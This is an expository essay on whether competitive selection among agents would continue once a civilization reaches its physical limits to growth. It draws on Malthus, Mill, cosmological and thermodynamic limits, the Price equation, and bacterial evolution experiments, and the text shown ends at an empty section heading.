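# Physical limits to growth and whether reaching them ends competitive selection

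## The question and the terms it needs

Physical limits to growth are limits on the size of a population or an economy, set by the supply of matter and energy and by how far anyone can travel. Competitive selection is the process by which some kinds of agent come to make up more of a population, or to hold more of its wealth, because they survive, multiply or gather resources better than others. An agent can be a person, a family, a state or a computer program, so long as it pursues goals and can hold resources. The question is whether competition would still decide which agents and whose values survive in a far future where many independent agents have claimed everything within reach and know nearly all the technology there is to know.

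Writers on the subject disagree. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues for stability, on the grounds that a society that has discovered essentially everything will face no more upheavals from new inventions, and that outsiders cannot upset it either if defence is much easier than attack. Assadi leans the other way in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, arguing that competition looks weak today partly because incomes are far above what people need to survive, and that this gap may not last once growth ends.

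The answer matters because the traits that help an agent survive and spread need not be the ones people value. If selection continues long enough, leisure, art and perhaps even consciousness could give way to whatever is more efficient, as Bostrom imagined in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). If selection stops, the values in place then could last as long as the resources do.

The spread of farming may be a past example of the first kind. Farmers got more food from a piece of land than foragers did, so farming communities grew larger and tended to win fights with foragers over territory. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the foragers they displaced, yet over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer. In Assadi's interpretation, nobody chose this. Assadi calls a future like this, in which competition takes the world in a direction almost no one would have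 chosen, an "evolutionary future". The farming case only partly supports expecting one at the limits of growth, because farmers spread while populations were growing and there was still land to take.

### Two old answers

Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, gave the grim answer in 1798, in *An Essay on the Principle of Population*. In the passage that Fordham University's Modern History Sourcebook reprints, he held that unchecked population grows geometrically (1, 2, 4, 8, 16) while food grows only arithmetically (1, 2, 3, 4, 5). After four such steps there is less than a third as much food per head as at the start, so hunger, or the fear of it, must limit the population well before then. On this argument, living standards keep falling back to the subsistence level, the income at which a population just replaces itself. Any ceiling on food would lead to the same result, even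 without the arithmetic series, and in a civilization that has claimed everything and invented everything, that ceiling would be fixed.

The argument does depend on people continuing to have children. Malthus took the "passion between the sexes" as a postulate. He granted that a few people lack it, but they do not seem to become more common. A biologist would now explain that people who lack it leave few children to inherit the trait.

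Half a century later, John Stuart Mill welcomed the same prospect. *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848) gave a chapter of Book IV to the "stationary state", in which capital and population have stopped growing. Earlier economists had dreaded it. Adam Smith assumed that most people in such an economy would have little to live on, and J. R. M'Culloch measured prosperity by how fast wealth increased. Mill thought the richest countries were always on the verge of the stationary state, and that only new inventions and the flow of capital into less developed regions kept postponing it. He disliked the "trampling, crushing, elbowing" that came with growth, and preferred a condition in which nobody is poor, nobody wants to be richer, and nobody need fear being pushed back by others. He thought knowledge and morals could keep improving in that condition, and inventions would at last shorten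 the working day.

Mill attached two conditions to this. Births had to stay at replacement, and he hoped that prudence and public opinion would keep them there once everyone understood that a new worker could find a job only by displacing another. The law also had to help spread wealth more evenly, for instance by capping what one person may inherit. He made an exception for rival nations, because a country that falls far behind its neighbours in wealth puts its independence at risk.

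For a civilization of many independent agents, that exception is probably the most important sentence in the chapter. Mill's escape from the struggle takes place within a country, under laws that bind everyone there, while the struggle between countries continues. The condition on births has a similar weakness, because people differ in how strongly they feel the need for restraint, and those who feel it least will tend to have the most children. Bostrom points out that if technology and institutions froze in their present form, people would probably evolve a stronger desire for children or an aversion to birth control. The pressure of public opinion would then have to increase with each generation.

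Both men were writing mainly about living standards. Neither the essay's opening argument nor Mill's chapter addresses the separate question of whether one sort of people would slowly replace another in a population of constant size and comfortable income.

### What stops growing, and what might then end

Territory, technology, population and income per head can stop growing at different times. Mill doubted that machines had yet lightened anyone's daily toil. He thought they had let a larger population live the same life of drudgery, so technology and population grew while the ordinary worker's life did not improve. Several rich countries today are in nearly the reverse position, with rising incomes but settled borders and flat populations. A steady state is a long period in which total usable resources no longer grow. This definition does not specify how many agents live on those resources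 or who holds which part.

The things that might end along with growth are also distinct. Agents might stop differing in how well they survive and multiply, or they might stop fighting. Pressure on their living standards might lift, or their values might stop changing. Ordinary talk about "the struggle" has long failed to distinguish these. Mallet notes in *The struggle for existence* that Darwin used that phrase for both natural selection and ecological competition, the crowding of organisms that need the same resources.

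Peace would not necessarily end unequal survival. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can Goodness Compete?*, separates two complaints about competition that people often treat as one. The first is that competition is wasteful. In an arms race, for example, every party would prefer that all of them had smaller arsenals, so a credible agreement can solve the problem. The second is that agents with some values may do worse than others even when nobody is wasting anything, and an agreement to stop the waste does not help them.

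Values could keep changing after selection had weakened. In *The Past and Future of Good and Evil*, Hanson thinks this has been happening throughout the industrial era in areas of life that markets do not run and where pressure to conform is strong. In his view, norms there drift in harmful directions because selection is too weak to correct them. He offers this only as a plausible reading of history. Even if it is wrong, a culture can change through fashion or faulty copying with no selection at all.

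### An island with room for a thousand

An imaginary island illustrates the separation. Its land feeds exactly 1,000 people in comfort. Nobody invents anything, nobody fights, and everyone dies of old age. Whenever someone dies, the islanders hold a lottery among the women who would like a child, and the winner has one. Population and income per head therefore stay constant.

Suppose one family line, traced through mothers and starting with 100 people, enters the lottery 5 per cent more often per head than everyone else, and daughters take after their mothers in this. The ratio of this family to the rest of the island then rises by about 5 per cent each generation. It begins at 1 to 9 and reaches 1 to 1 after about 45 generations, or 1,350 years at thirty years to a generation. After about 90 generations, or 2,700 years, the family makes up nine-tenths of the island. That is slow by the standards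 of politics but very quick compared with how long a civilization at its physical limits might last.

No islander has gone hungry or died early, and the island's territory, technology, population size and income have all stayed constant. Yet different people now live there, and almost all of them want large families, which only a minority once did.

The island has heritable variation, meaning differences between agents that pass to their copies, offspring or successors. Genes, upbringing or the copying of a program can carry these differences. Selection is the change in a population that occurs because some heritable traits survive, multiply or gain resources more than others. Selection pressure is how strongly a difference in a trait affects an agent's future share of numbers or resources, here 5 per cent a generation. A lucky run in the lottery does not count as selection. Carlsmith likewise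 excludes pure chance from competition, and is most interested in contests where winning increases the power to win again.

Either of two small changes would stop the process. If daughters did not take after their mothers, the family's extra children would enter the lottery no more often than anyone else's, and its share would stop growing after one generation. Or the islanders could give up the lottery and let each woman have exactly one daughter to replace her. Each family's share would then stay fixed, even though the land, the population size and the islanders' tastes were the same as before. The process depends on whether a dead islander's place goes back into a common pool and whether some families have a lasting advantage in drawing from it, rather than on whether growth has ended.

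Families can lose this contest even when they are wealthy. Surplus is the part of an agent's resources that it can spend on something other than its own survival, defence and reproduction, and all the islanders have plenty. A family that would rather spend its time on music than on raising children will still become a smaller share of the population. Bostrom distinguishes two ways a group can lose such a contest. It may run out of resources and die out, or it may keep its numbers while its share of the total shrinks. In a growing world, the second can be harmless for a very long time. If total resources are fixed, a group with a shrinking share of them has less and less, and if its share keeps heading towards zero, it will eventually die out.

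Real populations show parts of this pattern, though not in a steady state. In *Eco-evolutionary dynamics in a contemporary human population*, Pelletier, Pigeon and colleagues (2017) used parish registers from Île aux Coudres, an island in the St Lawrence River in Quebec, to follow women born between 1772 and 1880. Over that period, women began having their first child earlier, and family trees indicate that part of the shift was genetic. They estimate that without the genetic change, the population would have been about 12 per cent smaller after 108 years. The study is good evidence of inherited change during growth, though its main analysis rests on 220 women. Because the island's population tripled over the same years, the study cannot show what happens once growth stops.

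The same kind of selection pressure exists in a modern state. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* (2025) reports that among women with only primary schooling, having a first birth one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) later than average was associated with fewer children over a lifetime, by roughly 30 per cent of the mean. Among women with higher education, the figure was about 14 per cent. The pressure seems weaker among women with more schooling, but it favours earlier first births at every level of education.

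However, selection pressure does not guarantee change. *Divergent selection on, but no genetic conflict over, female and male timing* covers 350 years and up to 12 generations of another human population. Selection strongly favored starting parenthood earlier, and the trait had a strong genetic link to reproductive success, yet the age at first birth stayed relatively high. The researchers guess that this was because couples customarily put off having children until they could support them, in their mid to late twenties.

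If that guess is right, custom held selection back for centuries. Holding it back for millions of years would take a stronger constraint, such as a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. A world government could be a singleton, whether democratic or not, and so could a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. A singleton may contain many independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. It could deliberately alter selection among them, as a council on the invented island could by replacing the lottery with the rule of one daughter each.

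Such a council would not be a singleton if an independent island lay within sailing distance. It would then be in the position of Mill's nation among its neighbours, and might be unable to sustain the rule it preferred. Bostrom similarly notes that a government of Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach. He thought it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. If it does, whether selection continues would from then on depend largely on the singleton's decisions, and the physical limits would matter less.

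Assadi names two other conditions that could stop competition from steering the future. One is strong coordination among many parties without a common government. The other is a strong defensive advantage, in which resources are much easier to hold than to take. This may well be enough for the local authorities Assadi has in mind, which are so secure that each can set its own rules at home, but it would not be enough for the families on the island. Nobody there takes anything by force, so their holdings are already fully defended, and one line still replaces the others because places keep falling vacant. Security would preserve the shares only if each holding stayed permanently with its first owner, or with successors who want the same things.

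## What the physical limits are and how steady a steady state can be

The example assumed that the island could feed only 1,000 people. Real societies have usually found more land or got more out of the land they had, but compound growth makes a ceiling hard to avoid. An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year doubles every 35 years. Over 8,200 years, which is less time than people have been farming, it would grow by a factor of about 3 × 10⁷⁰, and the Milky Way probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms (Karnofsky, *This Can't Go On*, 2021). Karnofsky estimated the number of atoms by dividing a high estimate of the galaxy's mass by the mass of a hydrogen atom, the lightest kind. Nobody could leave the galaxy in 8,200 years without travelling faster than light, so every atom would have to support several economies the size of today's.

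Some readers objected that creativity could keep adding value without using more matter, and Karnofsky replied in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. The objection matters less for selection than for economics, because what agents can take from one another is mostly matter and energy. A society whose music keeps improving while its supply of both stays fixed is still in a steady state.

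Energy runs short sooner than atoms do. At 2.3 per cent annual growth, the rate used in a calculation on the blog Do the Math, energy use multiplies by about ten each century and equals the whole output of the Sun after 1,350 years. The galaxy has about 100 billion stars, so matching its output takes eleven more tenfold increases, or about 1,100 more years. On Earth, waste heat is a closer limit. The radio astronomer von Hoerner (1975), in *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion*, calculated that producing energy equal to 1.2 per cent of incoming sunlight would warm the planet by about 1 °C, whatever the fuel. That was only 317 times what people used at the time.

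Such calculations show what cannot happen better than they predict when growth will end. Von Hoerner also extended a curve fitted to 2,000 years of population figures, and it reached infinity in 2026. His other dates, for running out of space or food or overheating the planet, fell between 2020 and 2050, according to *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2018), which updates his calculations. Population growth has instead slowed from 2 per cent a year to around 1 per cent. Growth could also have sped up. If the economy doubled every year, it would reach Karnofsky's limit within about 250 years.

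### Why space does not rescue growth

Suppose settlers spread from one star in every direction at a constant speed v. After t years they have filled a sphere of radius vt, with a volume of (4/3)π(vt)³. That volume is growing by 4πv³t² a year, and dividing the increase by the volume gives a growth rate of 3/t. This rate doesn't depend on v, so faster settlers hold more space at every date, but it grows by the same percentage. The rate is 3 per cent a year after a century, 1 per cent after 300 years and 0.03 per cent after 10,000 years. Any population that keeps growing by a constant percentage, however small, must therefore outgrow the space it can reach.

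Von Hoerner gave an early form of this argument, crediting a private remark by his fellow astronomer Frank Drake. He imagined a civilization with ships almost as fast as light and a population growing by 2 per cent a year. The settled sphere could keep up with population growth only until its radius reached 150 light years. He thought it would then contain 30,000 habitable planets, which the population would fill in 500 years.

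He seems to have miscounted the stars. He assumed 0.06 stars per cubic parsec (a parsec is 3.26 light years) and wrote that the sphere held 500,000 stars, but 500,000 is roughly its volume in cubic parsecs, so it would hold about 30,000 stars. If 6 per cent of them have a habitable planet, as he assumed, there are fewer than 2,000 such planets and the population fills them in under 400 years. The correction slightly strengthens his conclusion that perfect space travel would put off the problem by only a few centuries. Eric Drexler made the same general point in a passage of *Engines of Creation* reproduced by the Foresight Institute. He wrote that exponential growth outruns cubic growth as easily as it outruns linear growth.

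A civilization can thus be close to a steady state while its frontier keeps advancing into unclaimed resources. After 10,000 years of spreading at constant speed, settlers have held 97 per cent of their volume for more than a century. Most agents would live far from the frontier, where their neighbours had already claimed the surrounding stars, even if races for unclaimed resources continued at the edge.

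### How far expansion can go

The frontier cannot advance forever either. The space between groups of galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate, so even light sent from here today can never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) proposed the name "affectable universe" for the region that something sent from here today could ever reach. Its radius is 16.5 billion light years, and it contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 per cent of those within the observable universe. A civilization travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter, because it could get only a tenth as far and volume depends on the cube of distance.

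About three galaxies a year pass out of reach, or one part in 5 billion of the reachable total. A delay of a million years therefore loses about 0.02 per cent of them, and a delay of a billion years about 20 per cent. Ord concludes that there is little cause to rush. Waiting a year would be worthwhile if it made the ships faster by even one part in 5 billion. This reasoning suits a civilization that acts as one, because an independent agent that waits may find that somebody else has taken the galaxies it wanted.

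Gravity holds the galaxies within a group together while the groups move apart. The Milky Way's group, the Local Group, has 55 members. Ord calculates that all galaxies outside it will be out of reach in about 150 billion years, and he cites earlier estimates of 100 and 175 billion. Other groups become isolated at a similar time. Most settlement would be over by then, since travellers moving at close to light speed could reach half of the affectable galaxies within 30 billion years and 99 per cent within 100 billion. Expansion would end sooner if it ran into the territory of other civilizations.

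After isolation, no army, migrant or message can pass from one group to another, so the exception that Mill made for rival nations would no longer apply between groups. It would still apply within each group, where rivals could hold billions of stars.

These figures depend on the standard model of cosmology, in which dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. Ord reports that the measurements fit that model to within about 10 per cent but do not yet exclude the alternatives. If expansion stopped accelerating, the number of reachable galaxies would have no finite limit. He suspects that resources would still be finite in practice, because much of the matter might decay before anyone arrived and other civilizations would claim some of the rest. If dark energy instead grew denser, expansion could eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and even atoms,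 and the plateau would end abruptly.

### Starlight and stored energy

Once a civilization's territory stops growing, it depends on the free energy within that territory, meaning energy that can still do work. Starlight is a flow of free energy that can be collected only as it arrives, and any that isn't collected is soon lost. The matter in stars, planets and gas is a stock, which its owner can use now or keep for later.

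Matter holds much more energy than stars release as light. Stars give off less than 0.1 per cent of their mass as light, by Ord's estimate, while matter spiralling into a black hole gives off about 5.7 per cent. A civilization that could capture that energy would get more than fifty times as much from a star's matter as from its light, although the engineering would be very difficult. Dark matter and the thin gas between galaxies make up 98 per cent of all matter, but nobody knows whether either is usable.

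Even so, the stock would do little to prolong growth. Suppose the Milky Way has 100 billion stars averaging half the Sun's mass, and a civilization can turn 5.7 per cent of that mass into usable energy. The supply would last about 400 billion years if the civilization used energy as fast as the galaxy now shines, but only about 1,000 years if its use started at that rate and grew by 2.3 per cent a year.

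### Whether it pays to wait for a colder universe

How much an agent can do with a given stock of energy may depend on when it uses it. Advanced agents might use much of their energy on computation, including running minds, and thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for one part of that work, erasing bits. Erasing a bit means setting a memory cell that may hold either 0 or 1 to 0. This makes the memory more orderly, so the second law of thermodynamics requires disorder, or entropy, to increase by at least as much elsewhere. If the entropy leaves as heat into surroundings at temperature T, the erasure takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and ln 2 is about 0.69. This minimum, called Landauer's limit, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature and about a hundred times lower at 2.7 kelvin, the present temperature of the radiation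 left over from the Big Bang.

A computer can in principle avoid most of this energy use by taking only steps it can run backwards. But it will still make occasional errors, and correcting them means erasing bits.

The background radiation cools as the universe expands. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, therefore argue that a civilization that wants to compute as much as possible should gather resources and go dormant until it gets colder. They offer this as a reason why nobody has seen aliens. The temperature would stop falling after about 1.4 trillion years, at around 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, because the accelerating expansion produces faint radiation. A joule would then erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as it does now, and the Earth's mass-energy would power more computation than that of the whole observable universe would today.

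By their own figures, the practical gain would probably be far smaller. Computing gives off heat, so a civilization that computes faster is also warmer. Suppose protons decay after 10³³ years and a civilization spanning a supercluster, a very large collection of galaxies, has to use up its ordinary matter before then. Its waste heat would keep it at 7.6 millionths of a kelvin. Each unit of energy would then allow about 350,000 times as much computation as it does at today's background temperature, which is a large gain but far less than 10³⁰.

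Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, raise the more basic objection that the entropy does not have to go into the background radiation. Today's universe is full of objects at different temperatures. Heat flowing from a hot object to a cold one can drive an engine that powers the erasures, while the cold object absorbs the entropy. This works until the two objects reach the same temperature. The process uses up negentropy, the gap between the entropy a system has and the most it could have. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of memory at any date, so waiting does not increase the number of bits that can be erased.

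They do accept that waiting could pay eventually. Suppose a civilization controls all the matter within reach and has used up every temperature difference inside it. The only difference left is between that matter and the cooling sky. For matter with heat capacity C (the heat needed to warm it by one kelvin) at temperature M, and a background at temperature T, the greatest possible number of erasures is

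N = (C / (k ln 2)) × (M/T − 1 − ln(M/T)).

If the matter is at 10 kelvin and the background is at today's 2.7, the part in the second pair of brackets is about 1.4. With a background a hundred times colder it is about 363, so waiting multiplies the yield by about 260. A civilization that exploited each small drop in temperature as it came would gain almost nothing after the first round. Bennett and his co-authors doubt that a more realistic model would show even this gain from waiting, since insulation has limits and heat would pass very slowly into such thin radiation.

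The objection seems right about the present universe. The claimed gain of 10³⁰ depends on treating the sky as the only place to put entropy, which won't be true until a civilization has used up everything else. The answer also affects how agents would probably behave. If waiting were advantageous from the start, an agent with secure holdings could leave them untouched. If Bennett and colleagues are right, it has a reason to seize even inert matter at a uniform temperature, because that matter can store entropy. Sandberg and colleagues also assume that a civilization has solved its internal coordination problems and can hold its territory against others. Independent agents without those advantages might lose whatever they saved.

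### The order in which things end

Physics gives no date for the end of invention. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that more than a million years should be enough to master the laws of nature and their technological uses, but this is an assumption. Karnofsky's scenario of explosive growth could bring technological maturity, when nearly every possible useful technology has been found, within a few centuries. The other dates have a firmer physical basis, although several are uncertain by factors of a hundred or more.

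| What ends | Rough date, in years from now | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of about 2 per cent a year | 2,500 to 8,200 at the latest | Starlight (Do the Math); atoms (Karnofsky) |
| Invention | Centuries to a million or more | Guesses, not physical limits |
| Unclaimed stars in the Milky Way | About 1 million | Travel at a tenth of light speed |
| Travel between groups of galaxies | 100 to 175 billion | Ord |
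| Cooling of the background radiation | 1.4 trillion | Sandberg and colleagues |
| Formation of new stars | 1 to 100 trillion | Ord |
| Galaxies, as their stars scatter | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ | Sandberg and colleagues |
| Ordinary matter, if protons decay | 10³⁴ or later | Sandberg and colleagues |

In a steady state, the energy supply would therefore stay nearly level for a very long time while slowly declining. Every star in the Milky Way could be claimed within a million years or so, but some would shine for trillions. If starlight faded evenly over a trillion years, it would lose about three parts in a billion in the 2,700 years that one family took to dominate the island. Selection and other processes that work over generations would have an effectively constant supply, and there would be time for hundreds of millions of takeovers like the island's.

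The plateau is less secure for agents who live on stored energy. A star's output limits how much energy anyone can collect from it in a year, but no similar limit applies to how fast a stock is used, so the stock lasts only as long as its owners restrain themselves. If several agents can draw on the same stock, each has a reason to use it up before the others do.

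## Whether selection needs growth

Selection could continue throughout a plateau lasting trillions of years, but only if it can work without growth. The invented island suggests that it can. George Price gave a more general answer in 1970 with an equation that splits any change in the average of a trait into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else.

### Price's equation

Take a population and a trait with a numerical value, such as the number of children a person wants. Agent i has the trait value zᵢ. Its fitness, wᵢ, is the number of successors it has at the next count, including itself if it is still alive. Δzᵢ is the average trait of those successors minus the agent's own. Then

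change in mean z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄.

E means an average over the agents present at the first count, and w̄ is their mean fitness. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and trait, which is the average of w × z minus the average of w times the average of z. It is positive when agents with more of the trait tend to leave more successors.

Each agent contributes wᵢ successors with an average trait of zᵢ + Δzᵢ, so the mean trait among the successors is E(w(z + Δz))/w̄. Subtracting the old mean and regrouping gives the Price equation. The proof does not depend on genes, and *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* points out that the equation also covers learning and culture.

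The selection term, Cov(w, z)/w̄, is simplest when the trait is membership of a group, with z = 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. *The Price equation program* (2018) sets out this case. The covariance is then the group's share, times everyone else's share, times the difference in fitness between them. On the island, the family that liked the lottery began with 100 of the 1,000 places. Its members left 1.045 successors each and the others left 0.995, so the selection term is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.0045. The family's share rose from 10 per cent to 10.45 per cent in one generation.

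The transmission term, E(w Δz)/w̄, covers every difference between successors and the agents they succeed, from causes such as mutation, poor teaching or a change of mind. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) explains that these differences are weighted by w because a parent with few offspring adds little to the population's overall bias in transmission. On the island the term is zero because daughters have the same trait value as their mothers.

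Population growth enters the equation only through w̄. If the population is constant, w̄ is 1 and dividing by it changes nothing. If every agent leaves twice as many successors, the covariance, the transmission average and w̄ all double, so the change in the mean trait stays the same. This is true of any growth that all agents share equally. The equation also holds for a shrinking population.

This settles whether selection can happen without growth, but not how strong it would be. The equation is true by arithmetic for any population, so it cannot predict the size of either term. *Price's equation made clear* also notes that not every covariance counts as selection. A covariance calculated from actual births would include luck in the lottery, so w has to be the expected number of successors given an agent's traits.

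### A tenth of a per cent

Given enough time, even a very small advantage is enough for a variant to spread. Suppose a population stays at a constant size and a new variant leaves 0.1 per cent more successors per generation than the usual type. If s is this advantage and f is the variant's share of the population, selection changes f by s × f × (1 − f) each generation, according to the standard model given in seminar slides hosted by KITP, a physics institute in California. Population size appears only in a separate term for chance, which is smaller in larger populations.

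In this model the ratio of the variant to the usual type grows by about 0.1 per cent a generation. For the variant to go from one in a million to half the population, the ratio has to grow a millionfold, which takes about 13,800 generations (the natural logarithm of a million, 13.8, divided by 0.001). Nobody would probably notice the variant for the first half of that time, because after 6,900 generations it is still only one in a thousand. By 13,800 generations after the variant reaches one half, the usual type is down to one in a million.

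With thirty-year generations, the rise to one half takes about 414,000 years. If agents lived for 10,000 years before successors replaced them, it would take 138 million years, still a small fraction of the time the smallest stars will shine.

These figures don't account for early loss by chance. A variant that starts as a single individual usually dies out, even if it has an advantage, because that individual may happen to leave no successors. Under the usual assumptions, its chance of lasting is about 2s, here one in 500. In a very large population, the same variant would probably arise many times, so one of its lines would eventually take hold.

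Chance matters more in a small population. Among 1,000 islanders, a single newcomer with an advantage of 0.1 per cent would have about a 0.23 per cent chance of eventually taking over the island, against 0.1 per cent for a newcomer with no advantage. Small differences in efficiency might therefore have fairly little effect on selection in a galaxy divided among a thousand owners, at least if each owner counts as one member of the population, but they would matter in a galaxy with trillions of agents. The number of independent agents at the plateau thus affects selection even if that number never changes.

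### What wins when there is no more room

Growth does affect which traits selection favours. Robert MacArthur worked on this in *Some Generalized Theorems of Natural Selection* (1962), and he and E. O. Wilson popularised the idea in *The Theory of Island Biogeography* (1967). They imagined a newly colonised island. At first resources are plentiful and the fastest breeders do best. As the island fills up, the advantage passes to organisms that cope well with scarcity. Biologists call this density-dependent selection, because a type's success depends on how crowded the population is.

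The names r-selection and K-selection come from the logistic equation, a simple model of population growth towards a ceiling. Growth per head is r × (1 − N/K), where N is the population size, r is the growth rate per head when the population is near zero, and K is the population the environment can support.

Suppose two types eat the same food. The quick type has an r of 10 per cent and a K of 1,000, while the thrifty type has an r of 2 per cent and a K of 1,100, because each member needs less food. While the island is nearly empty, the quick type grows five times as fast. When the total reaches 1,000, the quick type stops growing, but the thrifty type still grows by about 0.18 per cent a generation. This pushes the total above 1,000, and deaths among the quick type then outnumber births. Eventually only the thrifty type remains, with 1,100 islanders who each have about 9 per cent less food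 than islanders had when the total was 1,000.

A population can have a maximum size without staying near it. In *Density‐Dependent Natural Selection*, Roughgarden (1971) showed mathematically that mild environments favour a high carrying capacity (K) over a high growth rate (r), while harsh seasonal ones favour the reverse. If wars or accidents regularly emptied parts of a full galaxy, selection could still favour fast multiplication there.

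Ecologists later applied the scheme more widely than it could support. According to *r- and K-Selection Revisited* (Reznick, Bryant and Bashey, 2002), MacArthur and Wilson's own predictions about what would evolve took up a single paragraph. In 1970 Eric Pianka added a table that matched uncrowded conditions with small bodies, early breeding and short lives, and crowded conditions with large bodies, late breeding and long lives. Researchers then sorted species into the two columns, often without checking whether crowding limited the population. By the early 1980s most specialists had abandoned the scheme in favour of models that track which ages have the highest death rates and what causes the deaths.

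Experiments support MacArthur and Wilson's original idea much better than Pianka's table. Laurence Mueller and his colleagues kept some populations of fruit flies crowded for many generations and others sparse. Flies from the sparse lines became better at multiplying when numbers were low and worse when numbers were high, as MacArthur and Wilson would have expected. Larvae from the crowded lines became better competitors. They ate faster and climbed higher above the food before turning into pupae, but they did not switch to the slow way of life that Pianka described.

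The faster eating fits poorly with the idea that selection in a full world favours thrift. In these flies, larvae that compete well tend to use food less efficiently. The larvae all feed from one supply, so faster eaters take whatever slower ones leave.

Guppies in Trinidad show why growth rate alone is a poor guide to which kind selection will favor. Guppies that live alongside dangerous predators mature early and have many young, while those above waterfalls that keep the predators out mature later and have fewer. Reznick and colleagues simulated moving each kind to the other's streams, using survival and growth data from the wild but leaving out crowding. Populations of the fast-breeding guppies grew more quickly in both places, so selection should favor them everywhere. But when researchers moved real fast-breeding guppies to safe streams, their descendants evolved to mature later and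 have fewer young. A later analysis that included crowding found that each kind did equally well in its own environment.

Filling up the available space therefore seems to change what selection favours, but we can't assume that selection will then favour patient, careful or long-lived agents.

### Twelve flasks of bacteria

The longest experiment on selection in a constant environment began in 1988, when Richard Lenski set up twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from one ancestral strain. *The Forever Experiment* reports that the populations have passed 80,000 generations.

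Lenski's *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli* describes populations that each live in 10 millilitres of a liquid whose recipe never changes, with 25 millionths of a gram of glucose per millilitre. Glucose runs out first, which stops growth at about 500 million cells. Every day, researchers move one per cent of the liquid into a fresh flask. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations, and then have no food until the next transfer. The researchers also freeze samples so they can revive an ancestor and grow it in competition with its descendants.

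Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski reported the results of such contests in *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations* (2013). After 50,000 generations, the bacteria multiplied about 70 per cent faster than the ancestor in direct competition. Most of the gain came early. To test whether fitness was approaching a limit, the researchers compared two curves that both flatten with time. A hyperbola approaches a fixed limit, while a power law keeps rising ever more slowly. The power law fitted better. When they fitted both curves to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law also predicted the later measurements well, while the hyperbola's predictions were too low.

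A good fit over 50,000 generations cannot prove that fitness has no ceiling, since a distant ceiling would produce much the same data. It does count against the common expectation that populations reach a ceiling quickly. *Microbial Experimental Evolution* notes that twenty years earlier, a biologist might have expected these populations to reach their best possible fitness within a few thousand generations.

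The genetic record shows more continuing change than the fitness curve does. Good, McDonald and colleagues (2017), in *The Dynamics of Molecular Evolution Over 60,000 Generations*, sequenced the DNA of all twelve populations every 500 generations. They found signs of rapid adaptation through to the end of the 60,000 generations, with several helpful mutations often competing in the same flask. In most populations, two or more lineages also coexisted for long periods while each continued to evolve.

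Lenski had designed the experiment to make such coexistence unlikely. He used only one limiting food and kept the bacteria sparse so that their waste products would not build up and feed specialists. Coexistence can last when each type has an advantage while it is rare that shrinks as it spreads, so that at some mixture all the types do equally well. So selection in a full world need not end with a single winner, although a given type's survival would depend on having its own niche.

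The flasks fall short of a steady state in two ways. One population evolved the ability to eat citrate, which was in the liquid only to help the bacteria take up iron, so its food supply grew although the recipe stayed the same. The more serious difference is the daily transfer. For part of each day the bacteria have more food than they can use, and those that multiply fastest get most of it. In Roughgarden's terms this is a harsh seasonal environment, because each transfer cuts the population by 99 per cent and gives the survivors room to grow. The experiment shows that selection can continue for a very long time without growth from one day to the next. It is much weaker evidence about a world where there is never room to grow.

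### Closer to a steady state

A chemostat comes closer. Fresh liquid constantly flows into this vessel, while an equal volume flows out and carries some of the cells with it. The population settles at a size where cell division just makes up for the losses, and food is always scarce.

Simple theory predicts who wins. Let R be the concentration of the limiting food, μ a strain's fastest possible growth rate, H the concentration at which it grows half as fast as that, and D the rate at which the flow removes cells. The strain grows at μR/(H + R), so it breaks even when

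R = H × D/(μ − D).

The strain with the lowest break-even concentration multiplies until it has reduced the food to that level. All its rivals then lose cells faster than they can replace them. A high μ helps by lowering the break-even concentration, but a strain with a lower μ can still win if it is good enough at taking up food when little is left.

Stephen Hansen and Stephen Hubbell tested this in *Single-Nutrient Microbial Competition* (1980). They measured each bacterial strain alone and used the formula to predict what would happen when two strains shared a chemostat. In one pairing, the strain that grew faster on plentiful food lost to a slower one that needed far less food to break even. In another, they used a drug to bring the two strains' break-even points together, and both strains survived.

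The formula contains no term for how many new cells a strain makes from each gram of food. A strain that wastes half of what it eats can beat a thrifty one if it can keep growing at a lower food concentration. In a shared vessel, "living on the least" therefore means tolerating the greatest scarcity rather than using the least food. Mueller's fast-eating larvae fit the same pattern. Thrift would be more of an advantage if each agent had a supply that no other agent could use, so the kind of agent that selection favours in a full galaxy may depend on how secure property is.

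New types also arise and spread in chemostats. In *Evolution of Escherichia coli During Growth in a Constant Environment* (1987), Robert Helling, Christopher Vargas and Julian Adams started from a single clone and, after several hundred generations, found distinct types living together on a constant supply of glucose. Later work traced part of this coexistence to acetate, which one type excreted and another consumed. Together, these experiments are the best direct evidence that selection continues when total resources and total numbers are both roughly constant. But they were much shorter than Lenski's, and in all of them the outflow kept removing cells and making room for new ones.

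### The Red Queen and the possibility of a standstill

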